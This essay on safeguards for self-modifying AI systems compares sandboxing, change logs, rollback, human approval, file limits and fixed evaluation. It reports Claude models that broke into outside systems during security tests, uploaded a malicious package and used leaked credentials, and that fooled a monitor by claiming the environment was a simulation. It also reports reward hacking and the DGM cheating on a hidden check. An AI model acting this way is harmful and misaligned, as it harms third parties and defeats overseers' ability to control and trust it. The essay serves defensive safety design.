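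| Log of differences between versions | Changes that nobody can trace | Someone has to search and read it |
| Rollback | Continued use of a bad version | Loss of later improvements, and repeated testing of old versions |
| Human approval | Changes that a reviewer recognises as harmful | Reviewers' time, and slower improvement |
| Limits on which files may change | Edits to tests, logs or approval rules | Loss of any useful change to those files |

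**Fixed evaluation and selection.** Zhang and colleagues fixed the scoring and selection in their main *Hyperagents* experiments, and also kept the final test tasks out of the agents' reach. Withholding those tasks prevents agents from learning the final answers, but an agent can still exploit weaknesses in the tests used during the search. The DGM case supports hiding the checks as well as protecting them. The experiments on permission also show that old scores can become dangerous when the rules change. The people who maintain the system should therefore be able to change the evaluation, but the system itself should not.

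*Hyperagents* ran all generated code in sandboxed containers with a restricted workspace, no general access to outside networks, and limits on time, memory and computing power. Sandboxing can stop a bad change from doing damage even if nobody foresaw the change, but only if the isolation works.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

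None of these models was rewriting itself, so the incidents are evidence about sandboxes, not about drift in behaviour. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four, but it calls secure infrastructure only one of several necessary layers, because a model should also behave well when the other layers fail. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment. It now wants testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins.

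A log of changes lets people find out when a fault entered the system and which versions inherited it, though it doesn't prevent faults by itself. The DGM's archive made it possible to identify the change that led to the perfect score. The *Hyperagents* experiments also logged every prompt, tool call, code change and result, and the researchers released these logs for others to inspect.

Logs can become far too long for people to read. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident from January, which the company found only in August. A later search covered about 481 million, and a first scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. Automated reviewers also make mistakes. One kind of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was a simulation.

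**Rollback.** The best evidence for rollback comes from the experiments on permission, which show that an old version needs to pass the current tests before it runs again. If no version passes, the system should pause. Rollback also works for model weights, but more work is lost. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after signs of reward hacking, then resumed from an earlier copy with corrected training tasks.

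**Human approval.** A reviewer can object to a change that passes every test, such as the skill that skips the accountant's approval. But if the invoice system proposed 80 changes a month and each took 15 minutes to review, the accountant would spend 20 hours a month reviewing them, probably more than the system saved her. *Hyperagents* (Zhang et al.) warns that self-modifying systems could evolve far faster than people can audit or understand them, and that current safeguards may become impractical as the systems grow more capable.

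None of these studies measured how well people review self-modifications. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's review of the environments in which it trains its models. By spring 2026, the company was creating environments faster than it could check them, and people had to judge each one that automatic checks flagged. They dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use. Anthropic froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. A firm with fewer reviewers may do better to require human approval only for changes that affect payments, permissions or tests.

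**Limits on files.** The DGM could change only its agent's own Python code. Software has to enforce such a limit, because instructing the DGM to leave certain information alone did not work. Even a narrow limit doesn't guarantee safety. In SEABench, each agent could change only its instructions, its memory, or its tools and skills, and all three kinds of change led to failures. *Darwin Gödel Machine* suggests adding a part that the system can't modify and that can evaluate and stop the rest, but does not test this.

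For the invoice system, this kind of limit could block the March shortcut. The firm would put the approval check in a program that the system can call but not edit, and make that program the only way to write off a difference. The system might still save and retrieve the bad skill, but the write-off would fail until the accountant approved it.

### Whether the evaluation should become editable

The main argument for letting a system change its own evaluation is that fixed tests eventually limit its progress. In *Hyperagents*, progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and Zhang and colleagues think the fixed tasks and scores may be partly why. A system that could invent harder tasks might keep learning after mastering the first set.

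Fixed tests can also preserve human mistakes. The agents that predicted decisions on research papers learned from past decisions, so a higher score could mean they had copied the reviewers' biases more closely. A system that can edit its own evaluation might correct this, but it would need some other standard to recognise the flaw.

The first experiment in this direction changed only the rule for selecting parents. Hyperagents began with random selection and could rewrite the rule as they went. In all five runs, they soon arrived at versions of a well-known method that balances choosing high-scoring options against choosing ones the search has rarely tried. Their average score on the final tests in paper review and robotics was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random selection and 0.532 for the human-designed rule. None of these differences was statistically significant. The system could write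 a sensible selection rule, but there is no sign yet that it can write a better one than people can.

Opponents have the stronger evidence at present. The DGM cheated on a check that it could not see, and a system with permission to edit its checks would have an easier way to raise its score. Its scores would also be harder to interpret. Keeping the evaluation fixed did leave the permission experiments with outdated scores, but people corrected that by running new tests, without giving the system control over them.

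A system could also help write new tests without controlling the old ones. When the firm's bank introduces a new statement format, the invoice system could draft twenty test cases for it, and the accountant could check the expected answers. The existing tests would still apply unless she removed them. She would also need some cases the system had never seen, because its drafts might leave out the payments it handles badly.
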